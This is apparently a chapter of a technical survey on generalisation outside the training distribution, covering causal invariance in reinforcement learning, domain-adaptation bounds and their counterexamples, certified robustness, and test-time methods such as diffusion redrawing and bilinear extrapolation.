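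Suppose that in one environment a lamp at the junction is lit whenever the walls are grey, and the lamp and the wall colour predict the route to the bay equally well. In a second environment, someone leaves the lamp on permanently. Only the wall colour still predicts the route, so the agent should rely on colour.

Invariant causal prediction, a statistical method that Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, turns this into a test by looking for sets of variables from which a linear predictor works equally well in every environment. Zhang and colleagues apply it first to the reward, then to each variable it finds, until no new ones appear. They need the further rounds because the direct causes of the reward are not enough to predict later rewards. In CartPole, where a cart balances a pole, position and angle determine the current reward, but later rewards also depend on the velocities.

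"Invariant Causal Prediction for Block MDPs" proves that the full set of direct and indirect causes of the reward gives a φ_model abstraction in every environment in the family. An agent that keeps only these variables can therefore plan optimally in new environments from the family, if it has found the right set and knows the rewards and transitions for those variables.

Whether an agent identifies the direct causes of the reward depends on the training interventions. *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* (Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) states that one intervention on each variable is sufficient in the linear case with Gaussian noise. The interventions need not be realistic, so a simulator can use table colours that no real table has, but they must not alter the reward. If a robot's task is to reach a red target, recolouring the whole image may change the target too.

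Mozifian and colleagues also mention extreme friction as an acceptable intervention, but their theorem does not support that example. It covers changes that leave the MDP bisimilar to the original, and changing friction usually changes what an action does. Any intervention on a relevant variable raises the same problem. Identification requires such an intervention, but block structure requires the task dynamics to stay fixed, so Zhang and colleagues restrict which interventions are allowed.

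In a small test, Zhang and colleagues used three variables, the third of which was irrelevant, and trained in three environments with an intervention on each. The method discarded the third variable, and its predictions stayed exact when new environments set that variable to arbitrary values. An ordinary linear predictor gave it some weight, and even a weight of 0.01 produces an error of 10 if the variable is 1,000.

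The method has two serious limitations. It searches over subsets of variables, and the number of subsets grows exponentially, reaching about a million for 20 variables, so it cannot work on pixels. It also relies on linearity far outside the data. An agent can learn that wall colour matters without learning where the exits of a red junction lead. A linear model will still predict where they lead by extrapolating to red, but the prediction is correct only if the true relationship is linear there too.

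For images, Zhang and colleagues train a neural encoder instead, with a penalty if a classifier can tell from the representation which environment it came from. With two training environments, this encoder led to smaller errors than the baselines on new background colours and new camera angles, but the identification result does not cover it. They do give a general bound for learned models,

|Q^π(x, a) − predicted value| ≤ (J_R + γLJ_D)/(1 − γ),

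where J_R and J_D are the largest errors in predicted rewards and next representations, and L limits how fast values change with the representation. They argue that these errors depend on the total number of samples rather than the number of training environments. That seems too optimistic, because both maxima include observations from new environments. A million more images with the same two backgrounds would say little about a third.

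A user can check which variables the training environments changed and whether the relationships look linear in the data, but has to assume that the list of variables includes every cause of the reward and that deployment will alter only the irrelevant variables.

### From simulation to a robot arm

*BIFROST* (Deng and Hanna, 2026) uses the generalised metric to guide robot training in simulation. One image cannot show friction or contact forces, so the method does not assume block structure, and its encoder reads the history of observations and actions.

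The method starts with 200 trajectories recorded in the target environment. For segments of each recording, the simulator is set to the same visible starting position and replays the same actions, which pairs each real history with a simulated one. The encoder learns to predict the real reward and the next representation from each history in a pair, and to make these predictions agree across the pair. The encoder is then frozen, and a policy is trained entirely in simulation and run in the target environment without further training.

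The table shows success rates in two simulated mazes and for a real robot arm pushing a block, along with the arm's error in reaching a pose shown in a picture. BDA learns separate corrections for images and dynamics.

| Method | Maze, overhead view | Maze, robot's view | Pushing a block | Joint error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation only | 19% | 3% | 18% | 10.41° |
| Target data only | 46% | 16% | 25% | 9.22° |
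| BDA | 67% | 34% | 42% | 8.19° |
| Both domains, imitation | 59% | 37% | 33% | 9.16° |
| Both domains, offline reinforcement learning | 63% | 17% | 28% | 11.79° |
| BIFROST | 68% | 50% | 50% | 7.64° |

BIFROST had the best average in every column, but its lead is clear only in the maze with the robot's own view. The real-arm results come from three training runs per method, and the 8-point lead over BDA in pushing is about as large as the variation between runs.

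The value bound does not apply to the trained system, because the metric takes a maximum over all actions and applies to true states, while training reduces an average error over recorded actions and histories. BIFROST also trains paired histories to have similar representations but does not train the distance between different situations, so closeness in its representation is weaker evidence of similar behaviour than a small value of the metric.

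Before deployment, a user can measure how well the encoder aligns pairs kept out of training. The pairing is valid only if the same actions from the same visible start have equivalent results in simulation and reality. Deng and Hanna warn that this can fail in grasping, where a millimetre's difference may mean that the real gripper holds an object the simulated one drops. The encoder then learns to treat success and failure as similar. They also warn that a policy can reach situations in simulation that the paired data do not cover, where the representation is unreliable and training may reward the policy for exploiting the encoder's errors.

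## Guarantees for classifiers that align training and test representations

BIFROST could pair each real history with a simulated one because a simulator can replay the same actions. Training data for classifiers seldom comes in such pairs. A hospital might have labelled X-rays from its old scanner and unlabelled ones from its new scanner. Using both sets to train a classifier for the new scanner is an example of unsupervised domain adaptation. A "domain" is a distribution of inputs together with a rule for labelling them.

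A common approach is to train an encoder φ until training and test inputs have the same distribution of representations, and then to reuse the classifier that works on the training representations. A domain-adversarial neural network (DANN) does this in the same way as the image encoder of Zhang, Lyle and colleagues, with a penalty if a second classifier, the discriminator, can tell which domain a representation came from. Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019), in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*, write the general objective as

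training error + α × (distance between the two distributions of representations),

where α sets how much alignment counts.

### The bound behind the method

The usual justification is a theorem from Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*. It concerns classifiers with two possible labels. For every classifier h in a class H,

test error of h ≤ training error of h + d + λ.

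The first term is the error rate under the training distribution, which we can estimate from labelled examples. The second, d, measures how much the inputs have changed. It is the largest difference, over all pairs of classifiers in H, between how often the two disagree on training inputs and how often they disagree on test inputs. The third term, λ, is the sum of the training and test errors of h*, the classifier in H that minimises this sum.

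The proof compares h with h*.

1. If h is wrong on a test input, then either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. The test error of h is therefore at most the test error of h* plus the rate of disagreement on test inputs.
2. That rate exceeds the rate of disagreement on training inputs by at most d.
3. If h and h* disagree on a training input, one of them is wrong. The rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their training errors.

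Adding these up gives the bound, with the two errors of h* making up λ.

We can estimate d without test labels by training a discriminator to tell training inputs from test inputs. The discriminator must come from the class of functions that mark the inputs on which two classifiers in H disagree. If the best one in this class misclassifies 30% of the training inputs and 30% of the test inputs, d is 1 − 0.3 − 0.3 = 0.4 on those samples. Finding the best one is usually intractable, and a weaker one gives too low an estimate of d, so a discriminator's failure does not prove that the domains are alike.

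The estimate also has a sampling error that depends on the VC dimension of H. This is the largest number of inputs that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of 100 and a million unlabelled inputs from each domain, the published bound adds about 0.22 for this error at 99% confidence. Neural networks usually have far larger VC dimensions.

We cannot estimate λ from labelled training data and unlabelled test inputs, however much we have, because λ depends on the test labels. Suppose d = 0 and some classifier is perfect in both domains, so λ = 0. If we reverse every test label, the labelled training data and the unlabelled test inputs stay the same, but λ becomes 1. Ben-David and colleagues treat a small λ as the condition that makes adaptation possible. Assuming that λ is small is often reasonable, as with a spam filter for a new user, since people mostly agree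 about what is spam. But it is still an assumption about the test labels, and *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that every method without test labels needs assumptions of this kind.

### Perfect alignment with every answer wrong

Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, give an example in which aligning the training and test representations makes a solvable problem unsolvable. The inputs are single numbers distributed uniformly over an interval.

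| | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | −1 to 0 | 1 to 2 |
| Inputs with label 1 | Above −1/2 | Below 3/2 |
| What the encoder does | Adds 1 | Subtracts 1 |
| Representations | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 |
| Representations with label 1 | Above 1/2 | Below 1/2 |

Before encoding, a classifier that outputs 1 between −1/2 and 3/2, and 0 elsewhere, makes no mistakes in either domain. After encoding, the two distributions are identical but the labels are opposite. For example, the training input −0.2 and the test input 1.8 both become 0.8, but the first has label 1 and the second label 0, so any answer at 0.8 is wrong in exactly one domain. The two error rates therefore always add up to 1, and a classifier with no training error gets every test input wrong.

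The theorem still holds, because encoding raises λ from 0 to 1. Johansson and colleagues show that this risk is general. Fixing an encoder leaves fewer classifiers to choose from, so d can only fall or stay the same, and λ can only rise or stay the same. Alignment methods reduce the first two terms of the bound, while the third term, λ, may grow unobserved.

An encoder that replaced each test input x with 2 − x instead of x − 1 would align the representations just as well, but the labels would also match, so the test error would be 0. Both encoders achieve the lowest possible value of the training objective, so the data give no basis for choosing the one with zero test error.

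The same ambiguity can arise at the junctions. Suppose the training junctions are half grey and half blue, and the test junctions are half red and half yellow. An encoder can align the two sets by treating red as grey and yellow as blue, or red as blue and yellow as grey. Both satisfy alignment, which only matches how common the representations are. The encoder premise concerns which familiar input a new one resembles, so alignment alone does not establish it.

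These failures can occur even under covariate shift. In the example of Zhao and colleagues, a single labelling rule fits both domains, but the encoder gives −0.2 and 1.8 the same representation although their labels differ, so no single rule fits the representations. Johansson and colleagues note that a fixed rule is guaranteed to carry over to the representations only if the encoder is invertible, meaning that it never gives different inputs the same representation. But such an encoder cannot align two domains that have no inputs in common.

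### When the labels change in frequency

Alignment also causes errors if one label is more common in the test domain. Zhao and colleagues prove that, with perfect alignment,

training error + test error ≥ ½ D_JS,

where D_JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions of labels, a measure of difference from 0 to 1. If 50% of training patients and 90% of test patients have a disease, this gives a combined error of at least 7.3%.

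A simpler argument gives a stronger result. If the representations have the same distribution in both domains, the classifier must predict disease equally often in both. A classifier with no training errors therefore predicts disease for 50% of the test patients and misclassifies at least 40% of them. In general, the training and test error rates add up to at least the difference in label frequency between the domains, which is 0.4 here. *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, a 2020 follow-up, concludes that methods of this kind are "fundamentally flawed" when label frequencies differ. These methods can also fail when label frequencies match, as in the counterexample, where both labels are equally common in both domains.

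In experiments with three collections of digit images, Zhao and colleagues trained DANN on four pairs of domains. Test accuracy rose quickly for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while training accuracy kept rising. The decline fits the theorem, though the collections differ in more than their label frequencies. The experiments show that aligning for longer can reduce test accuracy, and that training accuracy can't be used to detect this.

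### Measuring the change in labels

Zhao and colleagues also prove a bound that replaces λ with the average difference between the training and test labelling rules, over whichever domain gives the smaller value. This difference is easier to interpret than λ, but it is not well defined if the domains have different supports.

Their own example illustrates the problem. They write the training rule as "label 1 above −1/2", which disagrees with the test rule on half of the test inputs, so the new term is 1/2. We could equally write it as "label 1 between −1/2 and 3/2". The two versions agree on every training input, but the term is 0 under the second.

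Chen and Xia (2025), in *General and Estimable Learning Bound Unifying Covariate and Concept Shifts*, avoid the ambiguity by pairing test inputs with nearby training inputs, as the first section described. The pairs come from the cheapest transport plan, as in W₁, with a small extra term that makes the plan unique. For absolute error, their bound is

test error ≤ training error + L_h S_X + S_Y,

where S_X is the transport cost, L_h is the classifier's Lipschitz constant, and S_Y is the average difference between the labels of paired inputs. In the aligned counterexample S_X is close to 0, but nearly every pair has opposite labels. S_Y is therefore close to 1, which correctly allows for total failure.

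Chen and Xia tested the bound by predicting the transition temperatures of mutated enzymes. They trained a small network on the largest enzyme family and applied it to 179 other families. The estimated bound was generally only slightly above the measured error, which is unusually tight for a bound of this kind.

However, estimating S_Y requires labelled test examples, and anyone who has those can measure the test error directly. The bound is more useful for finding out whether new inputs or changed labels caused a failure than for predicting one.

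### Other restrictions on the shift

Limiting the density ratio gives a bound without alignment. This ratio is how many times more common an input is in the test domain than in training. If the labelling rule stays the same and no input becomes more than five times as common, the test error is at most five times the training error. Importance weighting weights each training mistake by the ratio at that input. Johansson and colleagues warn that the resulting estimates vary greatly when some ratios are large. If one training scene in 10,000 is at night but half of the test scenes are, each night scene in training counts about 5,000 times. If training has no night scenes, the method cannot be used without further assumptions.

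Another option is to cover every test distribution within a given distance of the training distribution. Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with disjoint supports. For distance ρ, their bound on classification error can be rewritten as

test error ≤ sin²(a + b), where sin² a = training error and cos b = 1 − ρ²,

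as long as a + b is at most 90 degrees. The geometry explains why. Each distribution corresponds to a vector of length 1, and the part of it that lies on misclassified inputs has a squared length equal to the error rate. The training vector is therefore at angle a from the vectors with no error. The test vector is at most b away from the training vector, so its angle is at most a + b.

The table applies the formula to a classifier with a training error of 1%. The middle column follows from the definition of the distance.

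| Distance ρ | Largest possible share of test inputs outside the training support | Bound on test error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2% | 5.7% |
| 0.2 | 8% | 14% |
| 0.3 | 17% | 25% |
| 0.5 | 44% | 54% |

The bound requires no information about the classifier except its error rate, so Weber and colleagues could apply it to a large network trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. It also covers changes in the labelling rule, because the distance compares inputs and labels together. But the bound also requires a value for ρ, and they acknowledge that estimating ρ from data is largely an open problem, even when only the input distribution changes.

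They found the bound to be quite tight on Colored MNIST, a set of coloured digits, when they mixed training images with images whose colours they had swapped. This mixture is close to the worst case by construction, because the classifier relied on colour and so was right on the original images and wrong on the swapped ones. Its error rate was therefore the share of swapped images, which is exactly what the formula gives for such a classifier.

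Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Certifiable Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, certify individual predictions instead of error rates. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the representation and average the classifier's scores. If the average score for a class is 0.977, the averaged classifier gives the same answer for any change in the representation smaller than 2σ. That answer is correct only if the original answer was correct and the true label has not changed. The method also does not guarantee that the encoder will place a new input within 2σ of the original representation.

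In *Transformation-Invariant Learning and Theoretical Guarantees for OOD Generalization*, Montasser, Shao and Abbe (2024) assume a known class of transformations that leave labels unchanged, such as small rotations of an image. The learner applies every transformation to the training data and picks the predictor in a class H with the lowest worst-case error across transformations. With enough examples, that predictor's error under any transformation in the known class is at most ε above the best worst-case error in H. The number of examples needed grows with the VC dimension of the predictors composed with the transformations, divided by ε². For linear transformations and networks that begin with an unrestricted linear layer, this dimension is no larger than that of the predictors alone, because a linear map followed by a linear layer is another linear layer.

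In other cases, learning can require many more examples. Montasser and colleagues construct a class of predictors with a VC dimension of 1 whose dimension becomes arbitrarily large when the predictors are combined with the transformations. Any method that must choose a predictor from that class then needs correspondingly many examples. A larger class of transformations can also make the guarantee worthless. If it includes a map that sends every input to the same point, and both labels are equally common, every predictor has a worst-case error of at least 50%. Choosing the transformations therefore requires knowing which ones preserve the label. Turning an image upside down, for example, may not, because a 6 becomes a 9.

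### Features that stay stable across training domains

Density ratios and distances between domains depend on the test distribution, so they are unknown when no test inputs are available. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) notes this problem for its own bound. Its method trains on several domains, treating each in turn as the unknown test domain.

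Ye and colleagues, whose worst-case error the first section introduced, state what must connect the training domains to the unknown ones. The variation of a feature is the largest distance between its distributions in any two domains, for inputs of the same class. Its informativeness measures how well it separates the classes in every domain. An expansion function s limits how much variation can grow:

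variation across all domains ≤ s(variation across training domains),

for every feature that is informative enough. The function must be increasing, s(x) must be at least x, and s(x) must approach s(0) = 0 as x approaches 0. A feature that does not vary at all in training must then never vary.

If such an s exists, Ye and colleagues call the problem learnable. For a classifier that is linear in its features, they prove that the worst error over all domains exceeds the worst training-domain error by at most a constant times s(V), where V is the largest variation of any normalised combination of the features. The bound for general classifiers is much weaker because s(V) is raised to the power α²/(α + d)², where d is now the number of features and α comes from conditions on their distributions. If α = d = 10, the power is 1/4, so an s(V) of 0.01 gives a bound of 0.32 times a constant on the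 difference between the two errors.

Ye and colleagues give an example of an unlearnable problem. In every training domain, images with label 0 have a red background and images with label 1 have a blue one, but in the other domains the colours are reversed. Background colour is perfectly informative and has zero variation in training, yet it varies as much as possible across all domains, so no expansion function exists. This cannot be detected from the training data, so assuming that an expansion function exists means making an assumption about unobserved domains. Even so, Ye and colleagues found that they chose better models when they looked for low variation as well as high validation accuracy.

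### How many training domains are enough

Misleading features have more chances to vary when there are more training domains. In *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024) study the case where training and test domains come from the same distribution over domains. They prove that some problems require on the order of 1/ε² training domains to get within ε of the best achievable average error, even with unlimited data from each domain. Reducing the excess error from 10% to 1% could therefore take 100 times as many domains.

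In the hard case, the labels in each domain depend on the tosses of slightly biased coins. Unlimited data from one domain reveal the result of only one toss of each coin, so the learner needs more domains to learn which way each coin is biased. If the coins are strongly biased, the number of domains needed falls to the order of 1/ε.

The seven datasets in DomainBed, a standard test suite, have only three to six domains each. In earlier experiments with DomainBed, specialised methods did no better than minimising the average training error, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the shortage of domains.

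They tested this on Colored MNIST by varying how strongly colour predicted the label in each training domain. In the test domain colour was uninformative, and random label changes limited accuracy to about 75%. Plain training reached 67.0% with 4 domains, 72.3% with 10 and 74.4% with 192, so most of the gain came between 4 and 10 domains. The experiment was favourable because the training domains were equally likely to link a colour to either label, and the link tended to cancel out as their number grew, whereas real domains may all share the same misleading feature.

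The worst case also does not apply to every problem. *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?* (2025) introduces a "domain shattering dimension" to describe how many domains a problem needs, with nearly matching upper and lower bounds. But it also gives an example in which this dimension is very large and a learner designed with prior knowledge of the problem needs no training domains.

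*Generalization Bounds for Out-of-distribution Generalization* (ICML 2026) proves a lower bound on the error in new domains and shows that, under certain conditions, training simply to minimise average error comes within a logarithmic factor of the best possible rate. This offers another explanation for the DomainBed results. *How Many Samples Are Enough for Learning Across Domains?* (2026) similarly concludes from its bounds that learning within the training domains determines error outside them. These conclusions depend on how the domains are related, because in Zhao and colleagues' counterexample, training performance could not distinguish the good encoder from the bad one.

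*Rural Readiness* (2026) drops the assumption that domains come from a common distribution and lets an adversary choose them. Its lower bounds on the number of examples hold even if a single classifier makes no mistakes in any training domain or in the test domain.

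## Pulling a new input back towards the training data at test time

Most of the methods so far prepare an encoder in advance for the shifts it may meet. An alternative is to leave the trained system alone and convert each new input x into a more familiar one, p(x), when it arrives. The system then answers for p(x). If that answer is wrong for x, either x and p(x) have different correct answers or the system is wrong about p(x), so

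error on new inputs ≤ share of inputs whose correct answer changes + error on the converted inputs.

A small error on the converted inputs does not guarantee a small error on the originals. If p replaced every photograph with the same training picture of a cat, the classifier could label every converted image correctly and still be wrong about every original that didn't show a cat.

### Redrawing a corrupted image

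A diffusion model generates images by removing random noise step by step, which it learns to do from a collection of training images. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Back to the Source*, used one to repair corrupted photographs. Their method, diffusion-driven adaptation (DDA), works as follows:

1. It adds random noise to the corrupted image, which hides some of the corruption.
2. The diffusion model removes the noise, filling in the kind of detail that its training images had.
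3. After each removal step, DDA adjusts the picture so that a blurred version of it stays close to a blurred version of the input.
4. The classifier scores both the input and the redrawn image, and DDA averages the scores.

Too little noise leaves the corruption in place, and too much destroys the evidence of what the picture shows. Suppose an ideal diffusion model has trained on equal numbers of grey and blue junctions, and we use it without step 3 on a red one. If we add a little noise, it returns a grey junction wherever the exits lead, because grey is nearer to red in colour. If we add a lot, it returns grey or blue about equally often, again regardless of the exits.

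Gao and colleagues tested DDA on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial corruption. At the highest severity, DDA raised the accuracy of ResNet-50, a standard classifier, from 18.7% to 29.7%, compared with 76.6% on clean images. DiffPure, a similar method that omits steps 3 and 4, lowered ResNet-50's accuracy to 16.8%. On a second set of corruptions, chosen to be unlike the first, DDA helped ResNet-50 but slightly reduced the accuracy of two newer classifiers.

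*SteeringTTA* (Yu, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives results for each corruption on a smaller sample. The paper's own method redraws four versions of the image in parallel and favours those the classifier confidently assigns to one of its initial candidate labels.

| Corruption | No change | DDA | SteeringTTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 5.2% | 50.4% | 52.6% |
| Pixelation | 30.4% | 47.8% | 49.8% |
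| Frost | 20.8% | 27.6% | 29.4% |
| Fog | 21.4% | 18.6% | 18.4% |
| Low contrast | 3.0% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| Average of all 15 | 18.4% | 31.1% | 31.6% |

DDA does best on fine-grained noise, which resembles what a diffusion model learns to remove. Fog and frost also change the coarse structure of the image, and step 3 preserves that structure whether it belongs to the object or to the corruption. In one example, the classifier ranked the correct label for a frosted photograph of a salamander among its top five. After DDA redrew the image, the classifier ranked "spider web" first, and the salamander was no longer in the top 25. Better steering alone is unlikely to solve this, because even when Yu and colleagues steered with the true label, average accuracy was only 33.5%.

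The error on converted inputs, the other term in the inequality, is also a problem. In *Everything to the Synthetic*, Guo, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found that redrawn images still differ from real training images in ways that affect the classifier. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), their remedy is to fine-tune the classifier on synthetic images in advance. This can reduce errors on redrawn images, but it cannot restore a salamander that the redrawing has removed.

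The same trade-off appears with adversarial images, which are altered slightly to fool a classifier. In an example from *Divide and Conquer* (2025), doubling the noise setting moved the redrawn image away from its original class. To prevent this, *NADD* (2026) limits how far the redrawn image may move. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) found that diffusion shrinks changes that make an image look unnatural but largely preserves changes between natural-looking images. Diffusion should therefore be better at removing static than at correcting a misleading but realistic scene.

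### Redrawing with a general image editor

*Test-Time Modification* (Jadon, Niemeijer and Asano, 2025) replaced the special-purpose diffusion model with a general image editor and a written instruction. For driving scenes, the instruction is to make the scene a sunny, dry day and leave every object in place. The gains were much larger than DDA's. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 36.1% to 60.8% on ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet objects. On night-time street scenes, the average overlap between predicted and true regions rose from 28.6% to 46.3% across five models.

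This is probably partly because these shifts are new to the classifier but not to the editor, which has trained on a vast range of images. The instruction also draws on a list of expected problems, such as bad weather, so the shift is restricted. With a weaker instruction, the editor removed a car along with the snow. On a mostly daytime set of street scenes, redrawing alone reduced one model's score from 58.0% to 55.7%, while averaging the model's predictions for the redrawn and original images raised it to 58.7%. For a self-driving car, an average improvement like this would not make up for missing a vehicle.

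Other recent methods leave the input image unchanged. *Hidden Trajectories Don't Lie* (2026) trains small adapters that correct the network's internal features. *DOME* (2026) adapts the model to the incoming images and reaches 66.7% accuracy on ImageNet-C. DDA's accuracy ranged from 29.7% to 49.4% depending on the classifier, so a fair comparison with DOME would need the same classifier for both.

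### A certificate for small changes

Diffusion also comes with a guarantee, but only for small changes. A robustness certificate, as *DiffSmooth* (2023) defines it, gives a radius within which no change to the input can alter the prediction. To obtain one, we add Gaussian noise to the image many times, let a denoiser D clean up each copy, and take the most common answer of the classifier f:

g(x) = the most probable value of f(D(x + noise)).

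*Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that the certificate stays valid with the denoiser in place. This holds because D and f together form a classifier, and the proof works for any classifier. The radius follows from the same argument as in Ye, Zhu and colleagues' method, which adds the noise to representations instead of images.

*(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (2022) obtained strong results on ImageNet with an existing diffusion model and classifier, for changes of length up to 3. This is a small distance, since brightening every colour value in a 224 × 224 image by just 1% of its range is a change of length 3.9 (the image has 150,528 such values). Fog changes an image by far more than 3, and even for smaller changes the certificate does not show that the classifier's answer is correct.

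### Steering back to a familiar state

An agent, unlike a classifier, can leave an unfamiliar situation. This matters most in offline reinforcement learning, where a policy learns from a fixed set of recordings. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains why a policy that strays from the situations in its recordings may keep making mistakes for the rest of the trial. If it has a 0.1% chance of straying at each of 100 steps and errs at every step after that, it makes about 5 mistakes on average. If it returned after one step, it would make about 0.1.

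Mao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression*, train the policy to return. Their method, SCAS, first learns a model M that predicts the next state from a state and an action. It then takes a recorded state s and the recorded next state s′, adds random noise to s to get an unfamiliar state ŝ, and adjusts the policy π to reduce

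e^(α[V(s′) − V(s)]) · ‖M(ŝ, π(ŝ)) − s′‖².

The squared distance is small if the policy's action at ŝ leads to the recorded next state. The exponential weight favours returning to valuable states, and α controls how strongly. An earlier method, State Deviation Correction (SDC), has no such weight. *Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023) criticises SDC for forcing the agent back even when the agent could get more reward where it is.

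On 12 simulated locomotion datasets, SCAS had a total score of 810, compared with 735 for the best alternative and 715 for SDC. On six maze datasets, SCAS scored 411, compared with 392 for the best alternative and 289 for SDC. When Mao and colleagues added random noise to the agent's actions during testing, SCAS lost less performance than the other methods. This test was fairly similar to the policy's training, which also involved random displacements from recorded states.

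Steering back avoids the main problem with redrawing because the agent changes its real situation instead of a picture of it. Once it is back in a familiar state, the recorded behaviour is right again, provided that rewards and dynamics have not changed. But getting back can be impossible, as it is from the pit in the junction example, and trying can increase the error. Suppose a robot in the recordings moves from 2.0 to 2.5 metres along a corridor, and a push leaves it at 2.2 instead of 2.0. The policy has learned to move 0.3 metres from there. On a slippery floor where every movement goes twice as far, the robot ends up at 2.8 metres, which is 0.3 metres from its intended position, compared with 0.2 after the push.

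Mao and colleagues prove two results for MDPs with finitely many states. One is that, in any recorded state, the policy that best satisfies the correction objective takes only actions recorded for that state. This helps prevent the agent from leaving the recorded states, but does not guarantee that it will come back if it does leave.

Later robot methods have similar limits. *Latent Policy Barrier* (2025) leaves the original policy unchanged and uses a dynamics model to adjust its actions during a task, keeping the robot near expert demonstrations. *OGPO* (2026) uses recordings to train robots to return towards a goal after a deviation, but states that they may not recover from severe deviations that the recordings do not cover. *VG-Steer* (2026) steers a robot policy at test time and found that the gains depend on how competent the policy already is, since steering cannot supply a missing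 skill.

### A known input plus a known difference

Redrawing discards whatever makes an input new. Netanyahu, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Extrapolate*, keep the difference and try to learn what it does to the answer. They choose a training input x′, called the anchor, write the new input x as x′ + Δ, and predict

h(x) = ⟨f(Δ), g(x′)⟩.

Here f and g are neural networks that each output p numbers, and the angle brackets mean we multiply matching numbers and add the results. For example, x² has this form with p = 3, because (x′ + Δ)² = 1·x′² + 2Δ·x′ + Δ²·1. Methods that compare a new input with training examples in this way are called transductive.

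If the training inputs lie between 20 and 40, the differences between them lie between −20 and 20. The new input 50 can then be written as 35 + 15, a new combination of a familiar anchor and a familiar difference. An input of 61 would need a difference above 20 from every anchor. Netanyahu and colleagues found that their predictions were accurate up to about one training-range width beyond the edge of the range, as expected from this argument.

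The bilinear form lets us infer an unseen combination from the ones we have seen. With p = 1, the answer is a simple product. Suppose a small difference gives answers of 2 and 4 at two anchors, and a large difference gives 3 at the first anchor. The large difference must then give 4 × 3/2 = 6 at the second. The theorem extends this reasoning under three conditions:

- **Coverage:** training must include the equivalents of the three known combinations, and test inputs must need only combinations that these determine. A number κ measures how thin the coverage is, and larger values are worse.
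- **Low rank:** a formula with p features must give the correct answer exactly, for new inputs as well as training inputs.
- **Conditioning:** the features must vary enough in the known combinations, as measured by σ². If the first answer above were 0.2 instead of 2, the prediction would be 60, and an error of 0.1 in that answer could change it to 40.

If the training error is at most σ²/(4κ), then

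test error ≤ training error × κ²(1 + 64M⁴/σ⁴),

where M is the size of the largest correct answer and both errors are averages of squared errors. Since κ is at least 3, the bound allows a test error at least nine times the training error. The printed factor cannot be quite right, because it changes if we measure the answers in kilometres instead of metres, while the ratio of the two errors does not. The likely cause is that it compares M with σ, although M has the units of σ².

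The coverage condition is easy to check for a new input, but the low-rank condition is not. Suppose the correct answer for an input x is x up to 40 and 0 above 40. A two-feature formula fits the training data perfectly, and the input 50 passes the coverage check, but the method predicts 50 when the correct answer is 0. *Anchor-Based Function Extrapolation with Proven Bounds and Projection Guarantees* (2026) bases its bounds on outside information about the new region, such as a physical model, because samples from one region do not determine a function in another.

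Netanyahu and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with goals or object weights outside the training range. The table shows the average error at the end of each task.

| Task | Linear model | Neural network | Bilinear method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a new goal | 0.007 | 0.036 | 0.007 | 0.006 |
| Push an object to a new goal | 0.258 | 0.258 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| Strike a ball of new mass | 0.609 | 0.469 | 0.149 | 0.105 |
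| Move a ball with a robot hand | 0.337 | 0.331 | 0.147 | 0.035 |

The results are impressive, but the inputs suited subtraction well. The mass of the ball, for example, was supplied as a number. The method did well on periodic functions and much worse on polynomials. Low rank cannot fully explain this difference, since a polynomial of degree n has an exact formula with n + 1 features.

Later work has extended the idea to harder inputs. *Compositional Conservatism* (2024) applied it to offline reinforcement learning. *Known Unknowns* (2025) applied it to materials and molecules with property values outside the training range, but warns that the theorem may not fully apply there. The choice of anchor matters, and a bad one can be worse than none. In a polynomial test in *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (2026), the squared error was 0.73 with the best anchor, 0.80 with the third best,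 4.67 with a random one and 1.38 for a model without anchors.

The most developed successor is the robot policy in *Bilinear Flow Policy* (Jung, Sangeetha and colleagues, 2026). It compares camera images through a frozen encoder and learns which anchors make the action easy to predict. It predicts a distribution over actions, because averaging two good routes around an obstacle can produce a collision. In five simulated tasks with unseen goals, it succeeded 79% of the time, compared with about 30% for an ordinary goal-directed policy and 58% for the best competing method. On two real tasks, its success rate was 32 percentage points higher than the ordinary policy's.

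Jung and colleagues prove a similar bound on the error in the distribution of actions, assuming low-rank structure, coverage and an expert who always responds to a given situation in the same way. They also turn the coverage condition into a check that users can run before deployment to see which goals the policy is likely to handle. If training contained only grey and blue junctions, the check would flag the difference between grey and red as unfamiliar, whereas a diffusion model would just redraw the red junction's walls.

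### What networks do without help

If we do none of this, a neural network still produces an answer, and Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found a pattern in it. As inputs become less like the training data, predictions often drift towards a single constant. This is roughly the best prediction the network could make without seeing the input:

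c* = the constant c with the lowest average training loss.

For a classifier that outputs probabilities, c* is the frequency of each label in the training data. For a network that predicts a number with squared loss, c* is the average of the training targets.

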